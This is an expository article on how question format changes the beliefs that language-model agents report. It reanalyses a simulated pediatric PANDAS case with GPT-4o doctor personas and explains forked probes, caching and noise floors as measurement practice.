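# How question format changes the beliefs that language-model agents report

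## What a belief probe measures

A belief probe is a question that a researcher asks an AI agent in order to record what the agent says it believes. For example, while an agent is diagnosing a patient or tracing a software fault, the researcher may ask which explanation it favours and how strongly. The answer is a *stated belief*, which may not match what the agent's actions or internal states suggest. The probe includes the question's wording, answer options and output format, all of which the researcher fixes. Changing the format can change the answer even when the agent has learned nothing new.

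### How an agent produces an answer

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, an estimated probability that it comes next. To produce text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This process is called sampling. For example, given the question "Who directed Fight Club?", the software may pick "David" and then, with "David" now in the sequence, "Fincher" (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*).

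*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as code editors, web browsers and file systems. The agent's context is everything the model can read at a given moment, including its instructions, its own earlier notes and the output of its tools. The context often also includes a *persona*, a role the agent is instructed to play. One persona in *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a general pediatrician who is cautious about overdiagnosis. A researcher can store the whole context at a chosen moment as a *saved state*, then question that state as often as needed.

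A researcher probes a saved state by appending a question and letting the model continue the text. The model generates its reply the same way it generates the rest of the agent's text. For a model with fixed weights, the probability of answer *a* is P(*a* | *s*, *q*), where *s* is the saved state and *q* is the question. The answer therefore depends on *s*, *q* and random sampling.

Chance affects the answer more when the model reasons before it answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case without committing to a number. They collected several passages of reasoning for each case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. Roughly half of the variation in answers to the same case came from which passage the model had written before answering.

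### Three ways to ask about a server failure

Suppose an online shop's checkout server went down at 02:10 and an agent is investigating. The agent's context shows a code release at 01:55, memory use that began to climb soon afterwards, a disk that is 91 percent full and a burst of database timeouts. The engineer on call saves the state and wants to know what the agent thinks happened.

She could ask about one suspected cause: "Did the 01:55 release cause the outage? Answer skeptical, neutral or believes, and give your reason in one sentence." A plausible reply is "Neutral. The timing fits, but the database timeouts could have started the failure on their own." This probe is a *direct stance query*, a question about the agent's position on one stated claim.

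She could also ask the agent to propose the causes itself: "List the five most likely causes of the outage, most likely first." The agent might list a memory leak in the 01:55 release, a database out of connections, a full disk, a traffic spike, and an expired certificate. A *ranked-list query* is a probe like this one, which asks for several candidate answers in order of likelihood, before or instead of asking for a stance.

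Or she could put both requests into one prompt: "Name the most likely cause. Then say whether you are skeptical, neutral or believe that it caused the outage, and justify your position." The agent might answer, "Memory leak in the 01:55 release. Believes. Memory rose steadily after the release until the process died." An *entangled query* like this one asks for a top choice or a list and then for a stance and a justification, so the earlier answer can affect the later ones. Moore and colleagues compared these three formats on simulated doctors.

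The release came out as "neutral" in one reply, at the top of the list in another and as "believes" in the third. These replies do not necessarily contradict one another, because a ranking compares hypotheses with each other, while a stance judges a single hypothesis against some standard of sufficient evidence. Suppose the agent gave the release a probability of 0.40, the database 0.25, the disk 0.15 and everything else less. The release would rank first because it is the most likely hypothesis. It would also be more likely wrong than right, so "neutral" would be a fair stance and "skeptical" a defensible one.

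The formats also differ in who supplies the hypothesis. A direct stance query requires the agent to take a position on a claim it might never have raised. In a ranked list, the agent has to come up with the causes itself, so if one is missing, the engineer can't tell whether the agent would rate it as improbable or did not generate it.

With the entangled query, the model names its top choice before it generates its stance. The words "memory leak in the 01:55 release" are then already in its context as its own choice, so the relevant probability is P(stance | *s*, *q*, choice). The choice can also differ between runs, so two runs may both end in "believes" even though one is about the leak and the other about the database. A researcher who stores only the final label will count them as agreement.

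### Recording the answer

Categories such as "neutral" are easy to read and count, but the boundaries between them are often unspecified. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the Lockean thesis, which philosophers use to connect degrees of confidence to yes-or-no belief. Under this thesis, a proposition counts as a belief once its probability passes a threshold. A menu of three words doesn't specify the threshold, so two probes with the same menu can produce different labels for the same confidence if their wording shifts it. Verbal probabilities have a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models converted words like "likely" into numbers much as people do, except that the models' prior beliefs about the statement distorted the conversion.

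The alternative is to ask the model for a probability. For the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power that they could extract from all of a model's other answers about the same case. For weak models it had much less. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) supplied the answer themselves and asked five open models only for the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Direct stance queries may have the same problem, because the researcher always supplies the claim.

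A researcher with access to a model's output probabilities can read the probabilities of the answer tokens instead of asking the model to state a number. In Keeling and Street's example, the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", and a probability of 75 percent on "True" is taken as 75 percent confidence in the claim. The model does not have to describe its own confidence, but the token probability still depends on all the text before it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. Rescaling the scores would not remove the difference, because the order of the answers by confidence also changed.

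Part of the shift in the comparison between token and stated confidence probably occurs because a chat model may open its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, and each such opening takes probability away from the short answer. The results fit this explanation, since most of the shift appeared when the instruction changed and little when only the answer's position did. The two kinds of reading agree better elsewhere. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them on 191 hard science questions with one Llama model and found similar trends, with more scatter in the token readings.

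Probabilities are awkward to compare near 0 and 1, so analysts often convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A stated probability of 80 percent gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.2 gives −1.39. Log-odds can also be calculated from token probabilities. If "True" has probability 0.60 and "False" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the odds are 0.60/0.15 = 4 and the log-odds are again 1.39.

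Converting probabilities to log-odds stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20, while going from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 1.84. This suits the study of evidence because, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability. A log entry that is four times as likely if there was a leak as if there was none adds 1.39, which takes a Bayesian from 0.5 to 0.8, or from 0.8 to 0.94. At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite, so analysts have to move such answers slightly inward. Smolin and Wilder use limits of 0.0001 and 0.9999.

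Researchers who have only categorical answers sometimes repeat the question and count the replies. If 16 of 20 replies are "believes", the frequency is 0.8 and the log-odds are again 1.39, but this measures the agent's chance of giving that answer, not its confidence in the claim. An agent that gives the leak a probability of 0.6 and says "believes" to anything above 0.5 will say it 20 times out of 20. This matters more for stronger models. In the decisions that Smolin and Wilder recorded, capable models switched at a nearly sharp threshold, and stance labels may well behave the same way.

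### What "belief" can mean for a model

There is no agreed theory of belief for people or for machines. Research on language models commonly uses the word in three working senses.

In the weakest sense of belief, a probe measures a model's disposition to answer. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether models lie under pressure. They define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They ask the model three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. If the replies conflict, they record "no belief".

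In a stricter sense, a belief is a disposition to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. An agent that believes the leak exists should roll back the release before touching the database. A reply to a probe does not guarantee such a disposition. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reply may be text with no connection to any decision the model would make.

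Representationalists hold that believing a claim requires an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right part in producing behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that such a state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. A belief probe measures only how the model is disposed to answer, so claims about its actions or internal states need separate evidence.

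*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder tested this idea by giving models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments). They inferred a single number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is good evidence that one quantity underlies many differently worded answers.

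Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words like "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Smith and colleagues, despite their pragmatism, hold that model beliefs are unstable and depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the beliefs may be stable while the model's statements depart from them. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers leans towards something like the first reply, attributing "quasi-beliefs" to the conversation thread rather than to the abstract model.

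Each of Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts concerned a single yes-or-no event that the researchers had specified, and none asked the model to supply its own hypotheses. Their finding therefore supports the view that a common quantity underlies a model's answers to different questions about a given claim. It leaves open whether the same quantity determines which claims a model lists when nobody has named one.

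### Probe effect, belief change and noise floor

A researcher can run a sound comparison without settling any of this, as long as they keep track of which input changed.

A *probe effect* is a difference in stated belief caused by changing the probe while the saved state stays the same. The engineer sees one if she tries two wordings on copies of the 02:30 state and gets reliably different positions on the release. A *belief change* is a difference in stated belief caused by a change in the saved state while the probe stays the same, as when the agent reads a memory dump and its answer to the identical question moves from "neutral" to "believes". If she asks for a direct stance at 02:30 and switches to an entangled query at 03:00, both the probe and the state have changed, and she can't tell which changed the answer. She could find out by using both probes on both saved states.

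The *noise floor* is how much answers vary when the same probe is repeated on the same saved state. Suppose twenty repeats at 02:30 give probabilities for the leak that range from 0.35 to 0.50. Single readings of 0.38 before the memory dump and 0.47 after it are then no evidence that the dump changed the agent's answer. Repeating the whole investigation from the start does not measure the noise floor. Moore and colleagues ran each of their series of simulated medical visits three times and found similar trends but no two series exactly alike. The agents' conversations can diverge during such runs, so the same question may reach different saved states by the later visits.

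## The experiment that compared three ways of asking

Moore and colleagues at Stanford compared the three formats in a small experiment within a larger project. They had told ChatGPT "You are a pediatric neurologist" and noticed that it adopted both an expert's tone and the rigidity of real clinical disputes. They then built Ask WhAI, a tool for questioning role-playing agents during a simulated medical case, to find out why such an agent holds a view and what might change it. They released a preprint in November 2025 and published a revised version in conference proceedings in April 2026. Both versions contain the same answers, but the researchers interpret them somewhat differently in each.

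### A simulated child and her doctors

The patient is a seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms, separation anxiety and changes in her handwriting soon after an infection. The case fits PANDAS (pediatric autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders associated with streptococcal infections), which researchers first described in 1998. It was a good stress test because doctors in different specialties have disagreed for decades about whether an infection can trigger such symptoms, so they read the same record differently.

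The doctors are all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different personas. A run has about 15 visits, which Moore and colleagues call encounters. In each encounter, one doctor agent talks for three or four turns with a moderator agent, which usually plays the girl's parent. The script supplies a reason for the visit and some private observations, but not the conversation. The doctor then writes a summary, with diagnosis codes, findings and a plan, in a shared medical record that later doctors read. Another agent holds the test results and releases one only when a doctor orders a test that could produce it. After each encounter, the software gives the doctor a belief probe. Each run took 180 to 200 calls to the model and cost about $0.69.

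The agents' starting positions resembled those of their specialties. The neurologist thought infections were too common to infer that one was the cause, the rheumatologist found an infectious trigger plausible by analogy with other diseases, and the psychiatrist saw obsessive-compulsive disorder with an unusually abrupt start. The pediatrician, whose answers are used in the format comparison, tended to defer to specialists.

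The preprint includes a persona for a cautious pediatrician, who should not jump to rare explanations without clear evidence. The persona also mentions PANDAS, as a diagnosis that the standard pediatric handbook does not endorse as proven, and PANS (pediatric acute-onset neuropsychiatric syndrome), a broader category from later research. Both names are therefore in the agent's context before the first visit, so if either later appears in a list of diagnoses, the agent did not have to come up with it unaided.

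### The prompts

The paper describes each format in a line of its main text and prints answer templates in an appendix.

| Format | Main text | Answer fields in the appendix, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stance query | Is the case infection-triggered? Skeptical, neutral or believes, with a justification | Belief (rejects, skeptical, neutral or believes); justification, as if writing to a trusted colleague |
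| Ranked-list query | Top 10 diagnoses before any stance question | Belief (most likely); top diagnoses, as a free list; justification |
| Entangled query | Top diagnosis, then a stance on that diagnosis and a justification | Top diagnoses, ranked; belief (the same four options); justification that reconciles the list with the belief |

The main text and the appendix describe the prompts differently. The direct stance query has three options in one and four in the other. According to the main text, the list comes "before any stance query", but the appendix template contains no stance question, and its first field asks for the single most likely diagnosis. A fuller sample prompt, for a different scenario, asks for the ten diagnoses first and the most likely one afterwards. The order matters because a model that chooses one diagnosis before listing alternatives may write the list to justify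 that choice.

The entangled query has a more serious ambiguity about what the stance refers to. In the main text, the stance is about the diagnosis the agent has just ranked first. The appendix template has a "Belief" field but doesn't specify what the belief is about, and the appendix discussion treats the answer as the pediatrician's position on the infection hypothesis. An agent could easily be skeptical of one and not the other.

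### The pediatrician's answers

The table below gives the pediatrician's answers after five of the encounters. It includes a fourth condition, in which the researchers kept the direct stance query but changed the evidence by giving every agent a bulletin reporting that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised infection-triggered syndromes of this kind as a research focus.

| Encounter | Direct stance | Entangled | Direct stance, with bulletin | Ranked list |
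|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skeptical | Skeptical | Skeptical | Viral pharyngitis |
| 2 | Skeptical | Skeptical | Skeptical | PANS |
| 3 | Skeptical | Skeptical | Neutral | PANS |
| 10 | Skeptical | Skeptical | Neutral | PANDAS |
| 15 | Neutral | Believes | Believes | PANDAS |

Moore and colleagues conclude that the list format led the agent to raise the infection hypothesis and move toward belief earlier. They attribute this to the single word "diagnoses", which they think overrode the cautious persona and let the model reason as an independent diagnostician, a state they call "Sherlock mode". They suggest that the entangled query, which asks for a diagnosis and a stance together, pushes the model to make the two agree, so that its stated belief becomes partly "a test of internal coherence".

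### When the infection hypothesis appeared

The list column contains names of diseases, while the other columns contain stances. For the agent with the list prompt, the table can therefore show only when an infectious explanation reached the top of the list, not whether the agent's stance moved sooner.

Moore and colleagues put this at encounter 2, where the answer is PANS. But a diagnosis of PANS does not require an infection. *Pediatric Acute-Onset Neuropsychiatric Syndrome (PANS) and Pediatric Autoimmune Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Leonardi, Perna and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers who defined PANS in 2012 left the trigger open on purpose, partly because nobody can prove the cause in an individual child. The criteria for PANDAS do require an association with group A streptococcus, the bacterium behind strep throat. GPT-4o made the same distinction in a sample reply in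 the preprint, where the psychiatrist agent ranks PANS first and PANDAS fourth and explains that various infections or stressors can trigger PANS.

A pediatrician agent could therefore answer "PANS" to the list prompt and "skeptical" to the question about infection without contradicting itself. The agents' medical assumptions make this pair of answers more likely. Moore and colleagues found that all the agents treated a *current* strep infection as necessary for an infection-triggered diagnosis, although other post-infectious conditions do not require one. An agent that reasons this way and sees a negative strep test has reason to prefer PANS to PANDAS and to doubt an infectious cause.

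The answer at encounter 1, viral pharyngitis, poses the opposite coding problem. It is an infection, so a mechanical count of infectious diagnoses would date the infection hypothesis to the first visit. But a viral sore throat doesn't explain sudden obsessions, and the agent may have been naming only the girl's most obvious illness that day.

The infection hypothesis first clearly appears in the column as PANDAS, at encounter 10 or possibly earlier, since the table omits encounters 4 to 9. The direct stance query still produced "skeptical" at encounter 10, which is the sharpest contrast in the data. Someone who had run only one of the two probes would have described the agent quite differently. The two answers are compatible, though, because the most likely diagnosis on a list can still be more likely wrong than right. The persona's description of PANDAS as unproven is another reason for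 the gap, since a doctor can doubt that a syndrome is established and still consider it the best available description of a patient.

The appendix also overstates how far the agent moved under the direct stance query. According to the text, the pediatrician ultimately endorsed an infection-triggered diagnosis, but in the table its stance reached only "neutral".

### "Sherlock mode" and the word "diagnoses"

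Unlike the direct stance query, the list prompt doesn't name the infection hypothesis, asks for free text instead of a choice from a fixed menu of stances, and asks for several candidates. Any of these differences could explain why its answers look different. An agent asked for the most likely diagnosis has to name a disease, however cautious it is. The persona can affect which disease the agent names, but the agent can say that it isn't convinced by any of the candidates only in the justification.

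The entangled column is direct evidence against the explanation that the word "diagnoses" alone switches off the persona. The entangled template also asks for "Top diagnoses", yet the agent stayed skeptical through encounter 10. Both versions of the paper use this column to argue that asking for a diagnosis does not affect the in-character belief.

It is also unclear whether the agent left its role. The preprint reproduces a note that a pediatrician agent wrote in the medical record, where agents are supposed to be in character. In it, the agent lists PANS as a possibility, writes that the negative strep test makes a current infection a less likely trigger, and refers the girl to a psychiatrist or psychologist. A cautious pediatrician would do the same, so naming PANS was evidently compatible with the persona.

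The paper's comparison covers only the pediatrician. Comparing lists from several personas would better test the persona's influence, especially the neurologist and the rheumatologist, who started from very different stances. If their lists were nearly identical and matched the list from a model with no persona, that would be good evidence that the list format suppresses the persona's influence. If the neurologist's list put infection near the bottom, the persona would still be influencing the list.

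"Sherlock mode" has several meanings. In the preprint, it refers to the effect of the list prompt, to a type of simulation in which agents receive incomplete data and must identify what is missing, and to moments in conversation when agents drop their roles. In the proceedings, Moore and colleagues define it as "character-agnostic inference" and say it reveals the difference between what the model has diagnosed internally and what it reports in character.

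Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that persona prompts changed what models said but had little effect on their internal representations of truth. This is some outside support for the idea that a model can play a doubter without changing its underlying assessment, though they didn't test list prompts. However, the reply to a list prompt is also something the model says with the persona in its context. Moore and colleagues recorded a second stated belief, in reply to a different question, and did not measure internal states, so "internal diagnosis" is a hypothesis about the list answers.

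### Whether the entangled query changed the stance

The direct and entangled columns use the same labels, so they are the fairest comparison in the table. They agree at four of the five encounters and differ by one category at encounter 15 ("neutral" versus "believes"). The bulletin, which changed the evidence instead of the question, moved the stance by one category at three of the five encounters.

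This is hard to reconcile with the main text, where Moore and colleagues write that the entangled format produced "early top-diagnosis commitment with explicit belief". The explicit stance was "skeptical" at every listed encounter up to the tenth. Perhaps the early commitment was in the ranked diagnoses the agent gave with its stance, but the paper doesn't print them.

The coherence explanation predicts that the agent's stance follows its top diagnosis, so testing it requires those missing diagnoses as well as the stances. If the agent ranked PANDAS first at encounter 10, as it did with the list prompt, then it put a diagnosis it doubted at the top, and any pressure to make the two answers agree must have been weak. If it ranked something else first, then adding a stance question changed the ranking, which is an interesting result but not the one the authors describe.

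The template's wording may explain the shift at encounter 15 more simply. The entangled template includes an instruction to write a justification that *reconciles* the list with the belief. The model reads the whole template before it answers, so this instruction can influence the stance even though the justification comes last. Elsewhere in the preprint, Moore and colleagues report that beliefs shifted most reliably when a moderator or a prompt made the agent confront a contradiction. The instruction to reconcile does something similar, and the direct stance query has no such instruction. An entangled query without it might have produced "neutral".

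The paper is also inconsistent about whether there was an effect. In the preprint, the same appendix states that asking for the diagnosis does not affect the in-character belief, but later describes the final stance's change from "neutral" to "believes" as surprising. The proceedings version keeps the claim of no effect and drops the passage about coherence. The four matching encounters fit that claim, but the last row of the table appears to be an exception, which the revised text does not explain.

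### One run per format

Chance could explain that exception, because the table shows only one trajectory for each format, so each cell is a single answer. If the agent at encounter 15 is on the border between two labels and picks each half the time, whatever the format, two answers will differ half the time. If it picks one label with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, they will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A borderline state is most plausible at encounter 15, because the direct stance had just moved from "skeptical" to "neutral".

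The software can hide this variation because it stores the model's responses and returns the stored text whenever the prompt, model version, temperature and message order are all the same. This makes a run repeatable and saves money, but asking the same question twenty times then returns twenty copies of one answer. Measuring the noise floor requires bypassing the cache, which the software allows.

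The authors did repeat their runs in a different experiment in the same paper, which tested the order of the visits. They kept the question fixed and sent the girl to the neurologist, the psychiatrist and the rheumatologist in all six possible orders, with pediatric visits before, between and after. Each series had 16 encounters, and they ran each order three times. They scored belief in an infectious trigger from 0 to 10, and scores ranged from 3 to 8. Belief rose over the visits. The rheumatologist had the strongest effect on the pediatrician, and pediatricians who had seen the other two specialists' notes but not the rheumatologist's scored lower. The rheumatologist's own score was higher when the girl had seen the neurologist and then the psychiatrist than when she had started with the psychiatrist.

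These differences come from what the agents had in context, so they may reflect changes in belief, unlike the differences between question formats. They don't isolate the influence of colleagues' opinions, though. Test results enter the record only after a doctor orders them, so changing the order of specialists can also change the evidence. The reported p-values are very small, some below 0.0001, but they are too small if the analysis treated visits within one run as independent, because those visits share a record.

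No two runs of the same series matched exactly, which the authors attribute to the probabilistic nature of GPT. The same variation must affect the table comparing the formats, which has no repeated runs to average it out.

### Whether the probes stayed outside the run

Ask WhAI is supposed to question agents "out of band", so that the question and the reply never enter the dialogue or the medical record. According to the main text, the researchers changed only the probe format. If so, the format could not have affected what the agents did. With the cache on, the conversations would have been word-for-word identical across the three formats.

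Yet according to the preprint's appendix, the direct and list scenarios diverged in "diagnostic action" as well as in the timing of belief. In its account, the agent with the list prompt names an infection-triggered diagnosis by encounter 2 and "acts accordingly". Moore and colleagues repeat "acts accordingly" in the proceedings version, but neither version lists the tests, referrals or treatments that differed.

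This could have happened in a few ways. "Acts" may loosely describe what the agent wrote in its justification. The conversations may have been generated separately for each format and diverged by chance. Or the replies to the probes may have stayed in the agent's context, so that a pediatrician who had named PANS at encounter 2 had that answer as input at encounter 3. In that case, the later rows compare different saved states as well as different questions.

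The token counts are grounds for the same suspicion, but they don't settle it. An ordinary 15-encounter case used 381,000 tokens and one labelled "Sherlock Mode" used 570,000, or 12,600 more per encounter. A list of ten diagnoses with a justification takes only a few hundred. If the label refers to the list format, something besides the length of the replies must have grown, such as the conversations or the history that the agent reads before each one. But the label may refer to the type of simulation with the same name, in which case the token counts have nothing to do with the probes.

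### A rerun that would settle it

The experiment shows that different probes can lead a researcher to very different descriptions of the same simulated doctor. At encounter 10, a researcher using one probe would have reported an agent that favours PANDAS, while a researcher using another would have reported one that is skeptical of an infectious cause. Both would have described the agent's replies accurately. An entangled query may also push a stance toward belief late in a case, but a single one-category difference is weak evidence for this. The experiment does not establish that any format changed what the agent believed, or that one word overrode its persona. The authors' practical advice is sounder than their explanation. They recommend asking for both the diagnosis and the in-character stance, then finding out why they disagree.

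A decisive rerun would start from one simulated case and save the pediatrician's state after encounters 1, 2, 3, 10 and 15. The researcher would put every prompt to separate copies of each saved state, so that no reply could influence a later visit, and bypass the cache. Besides the three original prompts, three variants would separate the explanations:

- the list prompt with "explanations" in place of "diagnoses", to test the effect of the word;
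- the entangled query without the instruction to reconcile, to test whether the format or the instruction moves the stance;
- the entangled query with the stance before the diagnoses, to test whether the earlier answer affects the later one.

After each reply, the researcher would ask the same follow-up question, such as how likely it is that an infection triggered the symptoms. This would put all the formats on one scale, and the researcher would not have to decide whether PANS counts as an infection. The stance questions would also have to state the claim they ask about, so that "believes" always refers to the same thing.

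With 20 repeats, six prompts and five saved states, the experiment takes 600 first replies and 600 follow-ups. At the paper's average cost per call, this would cost four to five dollars, perhaps more because late encounters have long records. Twenty repeats are enough to detect a large effect. If "believes" came up 4 times out of 20 with the direct stance query and 16 times out of 20 with the entangled query, the gap would be nearly four standard errors. Smaller effects would need more repeats. Running the experiment on several independently generated cases would show whether the result depends on one conversation. Repeating the list prompt with the neurologist persona and with no persona would test "Sherlock mode".

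The paper gives gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an example of the model versions it used, and OpenAI will shut that version down on January 14, 2027. A rerun on a newer model could still show whether question format matters for agents that people use now, but it couldn't show whether the "believes" at encounter 15 was a fluke of GPT-4o's sampling.

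## Where to put the probe so that it does not change the run

A researcher can either ask the probe question inside the agent's conversation, where the question and reply stay in context for the rest of the run, or copy the agent's saved state, question the copy and discard it. The second method, a *forked probe*, keeps the exchange out of the agent's run.

### How an answer becomes evidence

Suppose the engineer with the failed checkout server asks her agent three times for the probability that the 01:55 release caused the outage. The agent first answers 0.40. Before the second question, it reads a log entry that is 1.5 times as likely if the release caused the outage as if it didn't. Before the third, it reads an entry that is equally likely either way. A Bayesian would answer 0.50 to both the second and third questions.

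If the engineer asks inside the conversation, the agent's context also contains its earlier answers. Suppose each earlier answer shifts the next one as much as another log entry with a ratio of 1.5 would.

| Question | Ratio of new log entry | Forked probes | Probes in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | odds 0.67, probability 0.40 | odds 0.67, probability 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.5 | odds 1.00, probability 0.50 | odds 1.50, probability 0.60 |
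| 3 | 1 | odds 1.00, probability 0.50 | odds 2.25, probability 0.69 |

The size of the push is invented, and in a real model the push could go the other way. In the last row, the agent's answer has risen by nine points since the second question, although it has learned nothing new about the outage. The engineer would probably mistakenly attribute the rise to the logs.

An agent also chooses what to look at next. After writing that the release is the likely cause, it may open the memory dump instead of the database log. From then on the probed run contains different evidence, and deleting the question and answer afterwards won't undo that.

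### The fork, step by step

1. Pause the agent between actions and save its state: the whole context, the model version and the sampling settings. If the agent keeps notes or files outside its context, save those too.
2. Copy the saved state and append the probe to the copy.
3. Let the model answer. Record the reply or the token probabilities, together with the exact text that went in.
4. Discard the copy.
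5. Resume the agent from the original saved state.

Every further question, including a repeat of the same one, gets a fresh copy of the run. The breakpoints in Ask WhAI, which pause a simulated case for questioning, serve the same purpose.

A copy of an agent with tools can also use those tools, for example to restart a server. The software should therefore block tool calls in the branch but leave the tool descriptions in the prompt, because removing them would change the state that the researcher wants to probe.

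### Two implementations

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models evidence piece by piece and recorded how their answers changed. In one task, a simulated user describes a quarrel taken from a Reddit forum, one fact per turn. After each fact, the software appends a multiple-choice question about whether the user was in the wrong, reads the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A and B, and deletes the question. It does this twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averages the results so that a preference for one letter doesn't favour either verdict. The model then replies to the user without the question in its context.

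In two of the four tasks, however, text from the probe stays in the conversation. In the coin-flipping task, the probe is the request to predict the next flip, and the conversation opens with that same request. In the film-rating task, the model must decide which of four profiles fits a user, and the software inserts the model's latest guess into the conversation as its reply. By the third reading, the context may therefore contain "Profile 1" and "Profile 2" as the model's own words. The main results for this task all come from such conversations, so a model's growing confidence in a profile may partly reflect its earlier guesses. Rerunning the task with a neutral reply in place of each guess would show how much.

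The coin task also shows why deleting the answer but leaving the question isn't enough. Samanta and colleagues gave a small Qwen model the same 100 flips in messages of different sizes, with a stock reply of "Noted." between them. Its answers differed from the Bayesian answer by an average of 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten and 18.2 with all of them in one message. The number of turns mattered for this model even though the extra turns added no information. Larger models were less sensitive to how the flips were presented.

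Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, use forks while training one model to persuade another. At each turn, the model being persuaded runs twice. The first run produces its reply, the only output added to the dialogue. For the second, the software copies the context, appends a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model is more open to the proposal than before, and has the model generate one token. The score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". The software then discards the copy.

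Reading one token involves no sampling, so it avoids the random variation seen in the visible replies. It also leaves no free text to misinterpret, and three questions together added only about 0.31 seconds per turn, or 14 percent of the time that the visible reply took. However, the scale is coarse. Because 83 percent of the scores were above 0.95 or below −0.95, they show little about degrees of openness.

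These forks keep the questions out of the dialogue, but the answers still influence later dialogues because Liu and colleagues reward the persuader for raising the scores. When they doubled the weight of this reward, their best persuader raised the other model's scores as much as before, but the share of test cases in which it won full agreement fell from 52.5 to 30.0 percent. An operator who stops or redirects an agent because of a forked copy's answers also lets the probe change the run, even though the questions never enter the agent's context.

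### What a fork does not fix

Probing a forked copy keeps the probe from changing the original run, but the question's wording, options and required format still affect the reply. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their readings can vary with the format of the question. If a direct stance query and a ranked-list query give different answers on two copies of one saved state, contamination of the run can't be the reason, but we still don't know which answer to prefer.

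Questions asked in the same branch also affect each other, just as they would in the main conversation. BayesBench uses this effect deliberately in a medical task where the model judges how urgently a patient needs care. One question asks for the urgency directly. In a separate sequence, the model first reasons about whether the patient tends to exaggerate or play down symptoms, then picks a label for the patient, and then judges the urgency again with its own reasoning and label in context. The two urgency answers can be usefully compared because the model gives the first without that reasoning in context. If the researchers had asked everything in one branch and kept only the last answer, they couldn't have known what the model would have said without the earlier questions.

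*Response caching*, which Ask WhAI uses, can also cause trouble because it returns stored replies and so hides the noise floor. *Prefix caching* is safe for repeated sampling because the model still computes a new answer each time. The server keeps its computations for the text that several prompts share and processes only the new question. Liu and colleagues roughly halved the time their probes took this way.

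A researcher who gets the same paragraph of justification twenty times should suspect that the software is returning a cached reply. The researcher can turn off the cache or add the repeat number to the key under which the software stores each reply. Putting the repeat number in the prompt would also force a new reply, but it would change the probe. Repeating a single-token reading on the same text adds almost nothing, because one reading already gives the whole distribution over the answer options. If the model reasons before it answers, though, the researcher still needs to sample several passages of reasoning.

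### The same problem in people

Experimental economists have worried for decades that asking subjects about their beliefs changes their behavior, and they can't avoid the problem by questioning a copy of the subject. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, had pairs of students play 36 rounds of a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. A match on one option paid the first player $3.80. Every other win, for either player, paid $0.20. Some pairs only played, while in others the players also guessed their partner's next move, or stated a probability for it and earned a little money for accuracy.

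Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, report that stating beliefs changed how people played, but only in the role with the lopsided payoffs. The effect occurred only in early rounds, and with the paid probability question but not the simple guess. They conjecture that the large prize attracts players more or less automatically, and that a demanding question about the partner makes them stop and think. A probe inside the conversation could affect an agent in a similar way. If it asks for a justification, the agent writes out reasoning it might otherwise have skipped, and its later actions may improve.

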